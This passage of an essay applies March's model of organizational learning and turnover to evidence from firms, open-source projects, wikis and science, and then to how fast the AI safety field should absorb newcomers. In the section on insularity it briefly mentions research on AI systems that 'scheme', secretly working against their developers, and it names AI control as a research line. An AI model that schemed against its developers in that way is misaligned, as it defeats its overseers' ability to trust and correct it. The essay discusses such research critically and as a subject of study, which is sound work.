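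This supports March's assumption that a code can preserve knowledge after the people who contributed it have left, but it doesn't show that newcomers improve the code. In Ton and Huckman's data, turnover at best does no damage. A store where everyone follows the procedures could have turnover for years without anyone asking a new employee whether the procedures are any good.

*Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019) offers some evidence that turnover can be beneficial, using data over time from 30 divisions of a single agency. For tasks with many prescribed rules, performance was highest at a moderate rate of turnover and lower on either side. March found the same pattern for organizations whose members adopt the code quickly. However, prescribed rules are an imperfect proxy for fast socialization, because a job can have many rules that nobody believes in.

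Other researchers have had trouble finding the same curve. *Labour turnover and its effects on performance* (Glebbeek and Bax, 2002) tested the relationship on data from firms. In their 2004 article on it, Glebbeek and Bax reported that high turnover was harmful but were uncertain whether very low turnover was too.

A firm can benefit from turnover without learning anything from its recruits, so even a clear peak in performance at moderate turnover would not establish March's mechanism. *Performance Costs and Benefits of Collective Turnover* separates the harm of disrupted work from the benefit of a better match between workers and jobs. If an outgoing person replaces a shy one in a sales job, sales may rise even though the firm has learned nothing about selling. In data from two retail firms, turnover brought some benefit of this kind in one and none in the other, and it did more harm than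 good in both.

### Newcomers in small groups

In an experiment, the researcher decides who leaves, which avoids one problem with company data. Argote, Aven and Kush (2018), in *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory*, had 109 groups of four people work online to build a small program that would sort news items, remove duplicates and let users search by keyword. The participants communicated only by text message, and each received different information about one of the program's parts.

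In some groups everyone could write to everyone else, while in others three members could write only to a fourth, who had to pass information between them. After a 30-minute practice task, the researchers replaced one randomly chosen member in some groups of each type. The newcomer got the same training and special information as the person who had left, but had missed the practice. The group then had 30 minutes to write the program and a few more to think of new features for it.

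The estimated effects of replacing a member were as follows:

| | Fully connected groups | Centralized groups |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the program | +0.7 | −1.6 |
| Useful new features proposed | −1.3 | +1.4 |
| Score for knowing who knows what | −2.7 | +2.0 |

These differences are substantial, since groups made about two errors and proposed about four features on average. The contrast between the two types of group is statistically significant on all three measures. The effects within each type are less certain. For example, the increase of 0.7 errors in fully connected groups is smaller than its standard error.

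Argote and colleagues explain the contrast by transactive memory, a group's shared understanding of who knows what. A group whose members can all talk to each other develops a division of labour that suits those particular people. It works well until one of them leaves, and a newcomer can't easily figure it out. In a centralized group, the newcomer only has to know whom to write to. Centralized groups also sent the newcomer a much larger share of their messages, whereas the fully connected groups tended to leave the newcomer out.

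The result agrees with Carley's simulations, in which hierarchies suffered less from turnover than teams did. It also shows a harm from partial replacement that is missing from March's model, where replacing one member has no effect on how the other 49 work together. Argote and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which groups that had one member replaced did worse than both stable groups and groups made up entirely of new people. The remaining members expected the newcomer to fill the old member's role and tended to ignore the newcomer's contributions.

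It is harder to say whether the centralized groups improved for March's reason. As in the pattern March described, their newcomers knew less than the people they replaced, yet the groups did better. But the researchers had given each newcomer the same special information as the person they replaced, so any new beliefs had to come from the newcomer's general outlook. The improvement seems to have come at least partly from the extra communication. The experiment also lasted only a couple of hours, so it can't show what happens when newcomers learn an organization's code and then begin to change it.

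Argote and colleagues cite a 1966 finding by Wells and Pelz that turnover improved the performance of groups of scientists. They expect benefits mainly in creative work, where a new perspective is more likely to be worth the disruption.

### Newcomers and bugs in open-source software

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source program, so its developers come and go much more freely than a firm's employees. *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Palyart and colleagues, 2015) studied five well-known projects: Angular.JS, Ansible, Jenkins, JQuery and Rails. Throughout the projects' histories, at least 80% of developers were either new or about to leave. Depending on the project, only 8% to 19% stayed for long.

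The researchers divided each program into modules and measured how much of each module's code newcomers had changed in the six months before a release. They counted people as newcomers only if they had not worked on any part of the project in the preceding six months. They then read the later corrections by hand to identify those that fixed real bugs, and divided the number of those fixes in each module by the module's size.

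In all five projects, modules with more newcomer activity tended to need more bug fixes. The correlation was clearly above zero in three of them. Activity by developers who then left the project showed no clear relationship with bugs.

The data from Foucault and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that newcomers harm quality. Modules where long-standing developers had been more active also needed more fixes, with a correlation clearly above zero in four of the five projects. Perhaps every change to a program risks introducing a bug, whoever makes it. The researchers tried to separate the newcomers' contribution from other factors, such as module size and the number of developers, but couldn't get a usable answer from their statistical models.

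According to Foucault and colleagues, Audris Mockus had found nearly the opposite in an industrial project, where quality suffered when developers left but newcomers had no effect on it. Mockus thought newcomers might have had no effect because the company did not give them important changes to make. An open-source volunteer can choose to work on an important part of the program right away, although somebody still has to accept the work.

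March would have expected newcomers to make more mistakes at first. To test whether newcomers later improve the code, the researchers would have had to check whether projects changed their standards because of them, and whether later releases had fewer bugs as a result. Bugs in the newcomers' own modules measure the harm from letting untrained people contribute, but not any later benefit.

### Wikis where the rules hardened

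Unlike most organizations, Wikipedia has a code that outsiders can read. Its policies, guidelines and advisory essays are wiki pages, and the site records who tried to change them and whether each change lasted.

The number of people contributing to the English Wikipedia grew exponentially until March 2007 and then began to fall. In an influential 2013 paper, *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker and colleagues attributed the decline to Wikipedia's methods of protecting quality, which they argued were driving newcomers away. Experienced editors had undone a growing share of newcomers' first edits, increasingly with automated tools, and a shrinking share of newcomers stayed. Both trends also held for newcomers whom experienced Wikipedians judged to be acting in good faith, so an increase in vandals could not fully explain them.

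The rules also became harder to change at the same time. From 2006, people began to edit official policies and guidelines less. Attempts to change them were more likely to fail as the site grew older, and when the editor was relatively new. Resistance to change grew much less for the informal essays.

Wikipedia's size and fame might make its history unique, and its decline coincided with the rise of Facebook and other sites that competed for people's time. TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018), in *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects*, therefore repeated much of the analysis on hundreds of wikis hosted by Wikia, where users mostly write about subjects such as games and television series. These wikis started in different years, so the researchers could separate the effect of a wiki's age from that of the date.

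TeBlunthuis and colleagues found the same pattern on Wikia as in the original study. The average wiki grew and then declined, and newcomers became less likely to stay as it aged. They were also less likely to stay if someone had undone their first edits. Longer-serving editors had more success in changing the rules, and the rules became more fixed over time. TeBlunthuis and colleagues could not repeat every part of the original study. They did not identify which newcomers acted in good faith, and editors on Wikia hardly ever used automated tools to reject edits.

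These communities had high turnover. On the English Wikipedia, 60% of editors contribute on only one day, according to research that Foucault and colleagues cite. In March's model, a steady supply of newcomers should keep the code from becoming fixed, but it became fixed anyway. In terms of the model, there are two possible reasons. Newcomers whose first edits are undone often leave, so the community loses their dissent just as it would if they had adopted the code. Those who stay have less influence on the rules than long-serving editors do. This is similar to Rodan's simulations, where learning failed when seniority alone decided who could teach the code.

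The wiki studies are therefore good evidence that high turnover is not enough if newcomers cannot affect the code, but weaker evidence that the code suffered. A rule may be hard to change because editors settled on a good one years ago, and experienced editors' proposals may succeed more often because they are better. The studies recorded whether a change survived but did not assess whether it was an improvement. People who make poor first edits may also be less committed, so some would have left even if nobody had rejected their work.

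Another result on Wikipedia is closer to March's prediction. According to Foucault and colleagues, Ransbotham and colleagues found that collaboration could succeed with moderate turnover, as long as newcomers brought more new knowledge than leavers took away. Together with the work on rules, this suggests that newcomers may find it easier to improve articles than to change the policies for writing them.

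### What happens to a field when a leading scientist dies

Members of a research field share views about which questions matter and which methods work, even though the field has no manual. The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth gains acceptance only because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists between 1975 and 2003. All were still active in research when they died, at an average age of 61.

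The researchers defined each scientist's narrow subfields by the content of articles, rather than by who cited or worked with whom. They compared the 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with about 31,000 similar subfields whose stars were still alive. Activity in the two groups had followed similar paths before the deaths. Since a death rarely has anything to do with the state of the subfield, this comparison shows the effect of a departure much better than most.

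After a star died, former collaborators published about 21% fewer articles in the subfield, while everyone else published about 9% more. Five years after the death, the increase had fully made up for the decrease. The additional articles were also disproportionately important, at least as judged by later citations:

| Where the article ranks by citations | Change in articles by non-collaborators |
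|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The number of the most highly cited articles rose by more than a third. The changes in the lower three quarters are too small to distinguish from zero.

Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield while the star was alive. In March's terms, they were newcomers to this code, but they had usually learned another one already. They worked on the subfield's main topics but drew on more recent research and on sources from outside the subfield, and they relied less on the star's own work. Their articles changed the subfield's direction by many small steps, and Azoulay and colleagues stress that they did not generally overturn accepted beliefs in the subfield.

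This is stronger evidence than the Motorola study that new ideas can enter when influential people leave. It also shows that departures and arrivals affect each other. In March's model every vacancy is filled automatically, but here outsiders could have entered at any time, and many did so only after the star was gone.

The stars do not appear to have kept outsiders away on purpose. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on a committee that reviewed grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health, and only three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. The increase was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially eminent star. Articles by non-collaborators rose by about 13% where the star had an above-median number of citations and by about 4% where the star did not.

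Some subfields remained hard to enter even after the star's death. Outsiders' output rose 22% in subfields where existing research covered a wider range of topics, but only 7% where it was more closely focused. It also rose 14% where few of the star's collaborators had served on grant committees, and not at all where more of them had. These differences are only suggestive, because closely focused subfields may differ from others in many ways and several of the estimates are imprecise.

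The findings don't quite support Planck. Azoulay and colleagues note that most tests have found little sign that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. Veterans may be willing to change their minds, yet their prominence alone may discourage others from entering the field. In that case, faster learning by veterans would not solve the problem.

The results also don't show that science as a whole gains when a leading researcher dies. The outsiders would presumably have worked on something else, and the study doesn't measure what other fields lost when they left. The subfield also loses whatever the star would have discovered.

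### When a field grows

A field can also gain newcomers without losing anyone, by growing. In a 2021 study, Johan Chu and James Evans found that the more papers a scientific field publishes each year, the more fixed its canon of highly cited work becomes. They argue that researchers who face too many new papers fall back on well-known ones, so a promising new idea is less likely to attract attention.

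March's rule implies nearly the reverse, since each additional well-informed dissenter makes the code more likely to change. But his model leaves out the time it takes people to read new ideas. If attention is limited, a hundred newcomers with different ideas may have less effect than five, even if some of their ideas are better than the field's accepted ones.

The two studies of science seem to have conflicting implications for a growing field. The work on scientists' deaths suggests that a field would benefit from more outsiders, since outsiders contributed a disproportionate share of the most-cited articles. The work on large fields suggests that more entrants could make established ideas harder to displace, if having more entrants leads to more papers.

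The conflict is smaller than it looks, because total output in the subfields that lost a star rose by only about 5%, and that increase is statistically uncertain. The loss changed who published and whose work they built on. In a growing field, newcomers arrive while the leading figures are still there, and Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders were reluctant to enter under those conditions. Many of the newcomers may also be those figures' students rather than experienced researchers from elsewhere.

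Chu and Evans counted papers, however, and a field's existing members can raise its output by writing more, even without newcomers. Their finding is therefore a reason to worry more about how much a field publishes than about how many people it admits. A field that took in many newcomers might avoid the problem if those newcomers published less or had another way to get their best ideas noticed.

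## What corresponds to turnover in a growing field such as AI safety

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Some of its members test what the systems can do, study how they work internally or try to make them behave as intended, while others work on laws and company policies. Many members are new because the field has grown quickly. March's model therefore looks relevant, but applying it to AI safety is an inference, because March simulated a single organization of fixed size and nobody appears to have adapted his simulation to this field.

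### Matching the model to the field

Each part of the model has a rough counterpart in AI safety, though some are much easier to observe than others:

| In the model | Nearest counterpart in AI safety | What people can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Shared assumptions about which risks matter and which research is promising | Course curricula, funders' priorities, admission criteria, topics of papers |
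| Socialization | Courses, fellowships and mentoring | How many people take part, and how many newcomers each mentor has |
| Arrivals | People who start working on AI safety | Staff counts, fellowship places |
| Departures | People who stop | Very little beyond the closure of organizations |
| Turbulence | Changes in AI that make a shared assumption false | How fast the abilities of AI systems grow |
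| Superior group | People who understand the problem better than the field does | Only substitutes, such as reputation |

Of the parts of March's model, the organizational code matches AI safety least closely. The field has no manual, and its members disagree about much, so it may have several overlapping codes rather than one. Its shared views also change. Among AI safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences, the most common subject from 2020 to 2022 was adversarial robustness, or how well a system withstands inputs designed to make it fail. In 2023 interpretability, the study of a system's internal workings, overtook it. The field was growing at the time, but that doesn't show newcomers caused the shift.

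Turbulence is easier to measure, at least indirectly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On their largely software-based tasks, this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public systems now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

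However, March's p4 measures only how often beliefs become false, and a more capable system does not make every belief about AI false. The belief that an expert can check an AI system's work by reading all of it may be true when the task takes an hour but false when it takes 27. A theorem about a training method stays true. So p4 is probably high for AI safety, but we can't calculate it from the growth in abilities.

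### How many people work on AI safety

Estimates of the field's size depend on whom they include. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand in 2025.

A more detailed count from September 2025 found the equivalent of about 620 full-time staff doing technical work at 68 organizations, and 489 doing non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, at 45 organizations. It includes safety staff at some of the large AI companies but leaves out many university researchers and others whose employers don't describe themselves as AI safety organizations. Some of its staff numbers are guesses.

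The growth rate is even less certain. A curve fitted to technical staff numbers since 2010 gives 21% a year. An earlier count put the whole field at about 400 people in 2022, which implies growth of about 40% a year up to 2025, but the later count may have found organizations that the earlier one missed. The figures from 80,000 Hours imply roughly 53% a year if the field grew thirtyfold in eight years.

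Research output has grown even faster. The three conferences accepted 370 AI safety papers in 2024 and 744 in 2025, and two of them accepted 999 in 2026. About 16% of the 2026 papers whose full text was available were linked to a known AI safety organization or funder, compared with five of the nine papers in 2019. Much of the growth therefore comes from machine-learning researchers who are not included in the staff counts.

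Training programmes now take in more people each year than the whole field had in the 2025 count. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by Kairos and Constellation that about 2,000 research fellows and 300 other fellows will train in 2026. Fewer than 2,300 of these will be new arrivals, because some fellows already work in the field, others will never get a job in it, and some are counted more than once. Of 647 people who had taken part in any of nine such fellowships, 21.5% had done at least one other.

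The programmes are also very selective. MATS is a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers (5.7%) for the summer 2026 round. Pivotal, another fellowship, accepts about 3% of applicants. Demand for places has grown unevenly but substantially. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 878 completed applications for its seventh round and 2,210 for its tenth. MATS also moved to three rounds a year in 2026.

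The data on exits are the weakest. There seems to be no published rate at which people leave AI safety, so any figure is an assumption. About 80% of MATS fellows from before 2025 went on to work in the field, but the other 20% include both people who left it and people who never entered it. Three of the technical organizations in the 2025 count, with about 25 staff between them, had closed in 2024, but many of those staff may have moved to other AI safety jobs.

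### Growth as a kind of turnover

March's organization takes in a newcomer only when a member leaves, whereas AI safety mostly adds newcomers. To compare the two, let g be the field's growth over a year and x the number of people who leave, both as a share of its membership at the start. The newcomers replace everyone who left and account for all the growth, so they number g + x, and the field ends the year with 1 + g:

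newcomer share = (g + x) / (1 + g)

If a field grows by 25% in a year and nobody leaves, newcomers make up 20% of its members at the end of the year. If 10% of the original members leave and the field still grows by 25%, the share is 28%. If the field doubles, half its members are new even if nobody leaves. In an organization that doesn't grow, the share equals x, the fraction of members who leave during the year, which is March's turnover rate if one period in his model lasts a year.

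The different estimates of AI safety's growth give quite different newcomer shares:

| Yearly growth | Basis | Newcomer share without exits | Newcomer share with 10% exits | Joined in the last three years, without exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | Technical staff since 2010 | 17% | 26% | 44% |
| 40% | Counts for 2022 and 2025 | 29% | 36% | 64% |
| 53% | Thirtyfold growth, 2017 to 2025 | 35% | 41% | 72% |

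The last column assumes growth has been steady for three years. At 40% growth, nearly two-thirds of the field would have less than three years' experience, even if nobody had ever left.

A field that grows steadily by 25% a year without exits has the same mix of experience as an organization of fixed size that replaces 20% of its members each year. March's turnover rate of 0.1 is per round of learning, which has no fixed length in calendar time, so comparing it with this 20% doesn't show that AI safety should grow more slowly. If people in AI safety have one round of learning a year, the equivalent turnover rate is 20% per round. If they have one a month, it is under 2%, close to the rate that worked best in Rodan's stable world. Nobody has measured which of these is closer to the truth.

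Growth has an advantage over turnover because it adds newcomers without removing knowledgeable members. In the settled organization from the earlier sections, with 24 of 30 dimensions right, a veteran who has learned the whole code scores no higher than the code and so has no influence on it. Adding ten newcomers therefore gives the code as many chances to improve as replacing ten veterans would.

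Studies of life-science subfields and of Wikipedia's rules suggest that real incumbents may have much more influence than the model's veterans, who have no vote. If incumbents in AI safety have similar influence, a field that grows without departures will benefit less from its newcomers than their share of its members would imply.

### When mentors cannot keep up

Growth also affects how well the field can teach. But in March's model, p1 stays the same however many newcomers arrive, because any number of members can learn from the code directly at the same time. That is roughly true of an online course. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people with a team of seven.

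In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a shortage of senior people who can supervise others is a major bottleneck for technical organizations. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers. Organizations therefore look for people who need little supervision, even when they have the money to hire more people.

If newcomers make up a share s of members, there are s / (1 − s) newcomers per experienced member. At 20%, that is one newcomer for every four experienced people, and at 50%, one for each. The ratio is the same whether the newcomers arrived through growth or as replacements. But an organization that replaced half its staff in a year would probably see that as a crisis, while a field that reached the same share by doubling may well see it as a success.

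Suppose experienced members can do only a fixed amount of teaching, so that p1 halves whenever the number of newcomers per experienced member doubles. The figures below apply this to the settled organization, with one round of learning a year and growth that has been steady for some time:

| | Newcomer share | p1 | Newcomers' original disagreements still standing | Members who outscore the code |
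|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% growth a year | 20% | 0.8 | 24% | 1.0% |
| Doubling every year, teaching keeps up | 50% | 0.8 | 56% | 1.1% |
| Doubling every year, teaching is stretched | 50% | 0.2 | 83% | 0.05% |

With a fixed p1, very fast growth leaves members less well taught on average but doesn't reduce the share who can improve the code. If p1 falls to a quarter, that share drops from about one in 100 to one in 2,000. Plenty of disagreement remains, but hardly anyone knows enough of the code's correct beliefs to fix its errors.

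A smaller fall in p1 could help. At 25% growth, reducing p1 from 0.9 to 0.5 would raise the share of members who outscore the code from about 0.9% to 1.4%, because newcomers would keep true but unusual beliefs longer. Some strain on mentors might therefore help a field that otherwise teaches its views very quickly.

So far MATS seems to have maintained its mentoring as it has grown. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports 63 newcomers and 20 mentors, or about three newcomers per mentor. In summer 2026 the programme had about 120 newcomers and 100 mentors. The shortage of mentors mainly affects how many applicants the programme turns away, and p1, the rate at which members learn from the organization, may have stayed much the same for those who get in.

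People who don't get in can still take courses, read and start research on their own. They may learn the field's written assumptions quickly but its unwritten skills slowly. The organizations MATS interviewed consider research taste, the ability to pick promising questions without constant guidance, one of the hardest skills to develop. Someone who has absorbed the assumptions but not the skill has lost some of a newcomer's independence without gaining a veteran's ability to spot mistakes. March's model can't represent these different learning speeds because people in it learn everything at the same rate, p1.

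AI may also reduce the number of places for newcomers. The organizations MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, as AI systems take over more of that work.

### Do newcomers arrive already taught?

March's newcomers have random beliefs, but people who enter AI safety through its training programmes have usually learned some of the code before their first job. According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 of the people BlueDot has reached now work full time in AI safety, which is close to the size of the whole field in the 2025 count. BlueDot may define the field more broadly than that count does, and its figure may be more recent, but a large share of the field has probably taken courses from this one small organization.

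Selection adds to this. MATS asked its summer 2026 applicants to rank AI risks and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering, which comes close to measuring agreement with a code. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors shortlisted 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth of scores but 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. Much of the gap arose because low scorers were less likely to reach the stage where mentors choose.

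Agreement may not have caused the difference. Someone who has studied AI risks carefully may both give the expected ordering and do better research. But a candidate who agrees with the field is also more likely to share its errors.

Connections matter too. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that mentors shortlisted 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organization and 7.2% of those who didn't. Still, 140 of the 189 people they shortlisted had no such referee, so the programme is open to outsiders. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of entry routes, notes that most of the programmes it lists require neither a doctorate nor earlier machine-learning publications. That widens the range of backgrounds, though people with different backgrounds may have taken the same course and come to the same views.

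Newcomers in March's model are most useful after a few rounds of learning. A short course before arrival could bring people to that point sooner, but several courses and fellowships in a row could take them past it. About 26% of the people who applied to MATS in summer 2026 had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, and many of them had probably kept learning the field's views in the meantime.

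The machine-learning researchers who write most of the conference papers on AI safety are a different kind of newcomer because they have learned another field's code, like the outsiders who entered the life-science subfields. They may hold more true beliefs that AI safety lacks, but they are less likely to have mentors or funders in the field who notice when they are right.

### Who knows better than the code?

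The superior group is the hardest part of the model to match in AI safety, because March's program selects its members by comparing everyone's beliefs with reality. Researchers can make this comparison for some questions. For example, they can plant a flaw in an AI system and check whether a new test finds it. But one of the field's central questions is whether its methods will keep working on systems far more capable than today's, and nobody can check that until such systems exist.

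Even questions about present systems are hard to settle. Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Some of the evidence is also secret. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, examined how much AI was speeding up research at the AI developer Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain.

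Without a direct test, the field has to use substitutes. In MATS's interviews, the strongest signal in hiring was having worked with the candidate or an endorsement from a trusted colleague. This is sensible if the colleague has good judgement, but it gives established people a lot of influence over which newcomers are heard.

MATS (2026) reviewed five rounds of selection and found that information from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the round. A standard programming test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards. Mentors rated fellows on four qualities, but a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation in these ratings.

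Two ways of assessing applicants can also pick out different people. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* found a correlation of only 0.03 between a test of research taste and the programme's main score for applicants, although both predicted mentors' choices about equally well. The correlations are weak partly because MATS had already screened out the weakest applicants, which makes differences among the rest harder to predict.

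A better way of predicting mentors' ratings would not solve the problem, because the mentors have learned the field's code. If they share one of its errors, they may give a lower rating to a newcomer who is right about it. Rodan's simulations showed that seniority has a similar weakness. Selecting people for agreement with the code would exclude everyone who could correct it.

The field could instead listen to newcomers without working out who knows more. Whether that would help depends on how accurate the code is. A newcomer with random beliefs is equally likely to contradict the code where it is right and where it is wrong, so the chance that the newcomer is right in a disagreement equals the share of the code's beliefs that are false. If the code is right on 24 of 30 dimensions, adopting newcomers' beliefs indiscriminately would introduce four errors for every one it corrected, but if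 the code is right on only ten, it would correct two for every one it introduced. AI safety doesn't know how many of its shared assumptions are false, so it can't tell which case it is closer to.

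## The arguments over how fast AI safety should absorb newcomers

People in AI safety argue about how quickly the field should grow, mostly in forum posts and comments. Their arguments don't rely on March's model, but we can restate each one as a claim about quantities in the model: how much newcomers differ from the code, how long they keep differing, and whether anyone listens when they are right.

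### The case for slower intake

People who favour slower growth think progress on a hard problem depends more on a few very good researchers than on how many people work on it. They believe many of the researchers most likely to make progress are busy dealing with newcomers instead of working on the problem. Some leading researchers, though not all, have complained in interviews that their working environment has got worse as people with less understanding of the problem have joined.

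March's model leaves out the possibility that newcomers slow down existing members. If newcomers to AI safety slow down the superior group, the few people who can correct the field's mistakes, growth could reduce what that group contributes, even if the newcomers are excellent.

Opponents of fast growth also worry that large groups push their members towards agreement. In the model, this pressure is p1. If it rises as a field grows, newcomers lose their distinct views sooner, and the field could double in size while exploring fewer ideas.

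Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, rejects the worry about quality in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), a post on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers use. Kidd discusses growing the field 10 to 100 times in eight years, or 33% to 78% a year. He argues that if growth attracts many weak candidates, funders and advanced programmes can keep their standards high, and forums can make poor posts less visible. He expects the field would achieve more in total even if the average researcher got worse.

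A commenter with long experience selecting grant recipients replied that this doesn't preserve standards, because people whom the field attracts and then turns away still want its jobs and money. Some will learn to look like good candidates, and others will press for lower standards, as has happened at elite universities. Kidd answered that MATS had felt little such pressure from the people it rejects.

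This objection is fundamental because March's mechanism depends on ranking members reliably. If growth makes good judgement harder to recognize, a field could take in many newcomers who are right about its mistakes and learn nothing from them.

Kidd and the commenter also disagreed about whether MATS participants had improved. The programme's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and Kidd reports that mentors' ratings, job placements and programming scores rose. The commenter thought the typical participant had got worse, and claimed that half of them couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd thinks this is wrong. Another commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders*, who had attended the fourth and eighth rounds, guessed that quality had fallen slightly. This commenter had met some participants in the eighth round who seemed never to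 have thought about the danger, but believed that most were very concerned about it.

Kidd and the critic may both be right, because Kidd is mainly measuring technical skill and the critic is measuring familiarity with the field's reasoning. In March's terms, participants who don't know that reasoning have learned less of the code, including its errors. The falling acceptance rate doesn't settle the disagreement, since it could mean that the programme has become choosier or that more people are trying to game it.

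A third commenter compared fast growth to the "Eternal September" of 1993, when a constant stream of new users overwhelmed the customs of Usenet, an early network of online forums. If a field grows slowly enough, each group of newcomers has time to absorb its knowledge and pass it on to the next. In the model's terms, growing too fast lowers p1 because mentors have too many newcomers to teach.

### The case for faster intake

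People who want faster growth usually point to the amount of work to be done. 80,000 Hours argues that the field needs more people in nearly every kind of role because the AI industry's funding and staff are growing even faster than AI safety's. Kidd thinks many existing lines of research could absorb more people, including AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they have harmful goals. He reports that at MATS, fellow applications were growing by 80% a year and mentor applications by 120%, while the number of people who ended up in research jobs was growing by only 25%.

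This is mainly an argument for exploitation. Newcomers who carry out research that the field already considers worthwhile don't need to disagree with the code, and it may be easier for everyone if they don't. March's simulation can't test this argument because it scores what members know rather than how much work they do, so five well-informed members score as high as 50.

Kidd's other argument, which is closer to March's, is that most capable people work outside AI safety, so if the field is short of good ideas, it should let many more people try theirs. 80,000 Hours adds that the best performers are far more productive than their peers, so reaching the exceptional few is valuable. In March's model, where newcomers' beliefs are random, a larger pool helps only modestly. The best of 100 newcomers is right on about 16.7 of 30 dimensions, and the best of 1,000 on about 18.7. If research ability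 varies more widely than this, recruiting from a larger pool will help more, but only if the field can recognize the best people in it.

It is also unclear whether the field is short of newcomers or of people to lead them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring, agrees with MATS that senior people are scarce, but finds many gaps in the evidence and some outdated or unreliable sources. Hiring more juniors won't relieve a shortage of leaders until some of them have become senior.

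Faster intake can also go wrong if newcomers take up the wrong problems. *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) argues that most of the field works on problems because they are easy, not because solving them might be necessary for human survival. If so, and if easy problems also attract most newcomers, growth adds people who already share the field's error. The field would then more closely resemble the simulations of March's model with misinformed founders, in which the code absorbed the majority's mistakes.

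A commenter who had helped with recruitment workshops from 2018 to 2020 said their clearest effect on any participant was that, a few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning to help make AI more capable at OpenAI. March's model includes newcomers who are wrong, but not newcomers who leave and make the organization's problem harder.

### Is the field too insular?

Other critics care less about the number of newcomers than about where they come from and whom the field listens to. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the field's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), the team described a close-knit community that had its own jargon and relied heavily on trust and reputation, and saw a risk that its members would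 all come to think alike.

Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, interviewed Ahmed and other critics. Ahmed had wanted to know how outsiders encounter the community. Some were computer science professors who accepted grants that freed them from teaching, without looking into the funders' ideas. Others told her they didn't agree with all of the community's ideas but liked the people. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue containing the study, described a well-funded recruitment effort that draws scientists and policy specialists into one ideology.

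If Metcalf is right, the field selects for agreement and socializes newcomers quickly, so it can grow without gaining many new beliefs. But the people who told Ahmed that they disagreed had evidently kept some views of their own. The study also describes how the community forms and spreads its beliefs, which doesn't show that they are false, because a close-knit field with an accurate code might look much the same.

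Celia Ford's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, gives more specific examples of what outsiders might notice. Researchers in natural language processing, an older branch of AI, complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. Other researchers warn that studies of whether AI systems "scheme", or secretly work against their developers, may repeat the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach apes language 50 years ago. Most papers that report scheming come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expect dangerous AI soon and may therefore read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

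In these cases, outsiders may hold true beliefs that the code lacks, but they can correct it without joining the field. In March's model the code learns only from members, whereas in science an outsider can review a paper or publish a reply. The examples therefore support outside review at least as strongly as they support faster hiring.

Outsiders still need some way to be heard. Even researchers who work on alignment professionally must gain the trust of existing members to join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. A reader of Transformer wrote that people from outside the community who don't share its pessimism feel ostracized once they join an organization. This is only an anecdote, but if the experience is common, the field loses dissenters much as the organizations in Schneider's account lose their misfits.

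Insularity also saves time. One researcher told Ford that it is much easier to hire someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time given how fast AI is moving.

Some readers of Transformer thought the criticism was out of date. Before ChatGPT, programmes recruited mainly from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and from the related rationalist community around LessWrong. They now recruit much more widely, for example by advertising on LinkedIn. The reader who made this point also called the variety of organizations and research approaches astounding. Wider recruitment makes newcomers more likely to arrive with different beliefs, but doesn't guarantee that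 they keep those beliefs or influence the field.

### How much did experts disagree?

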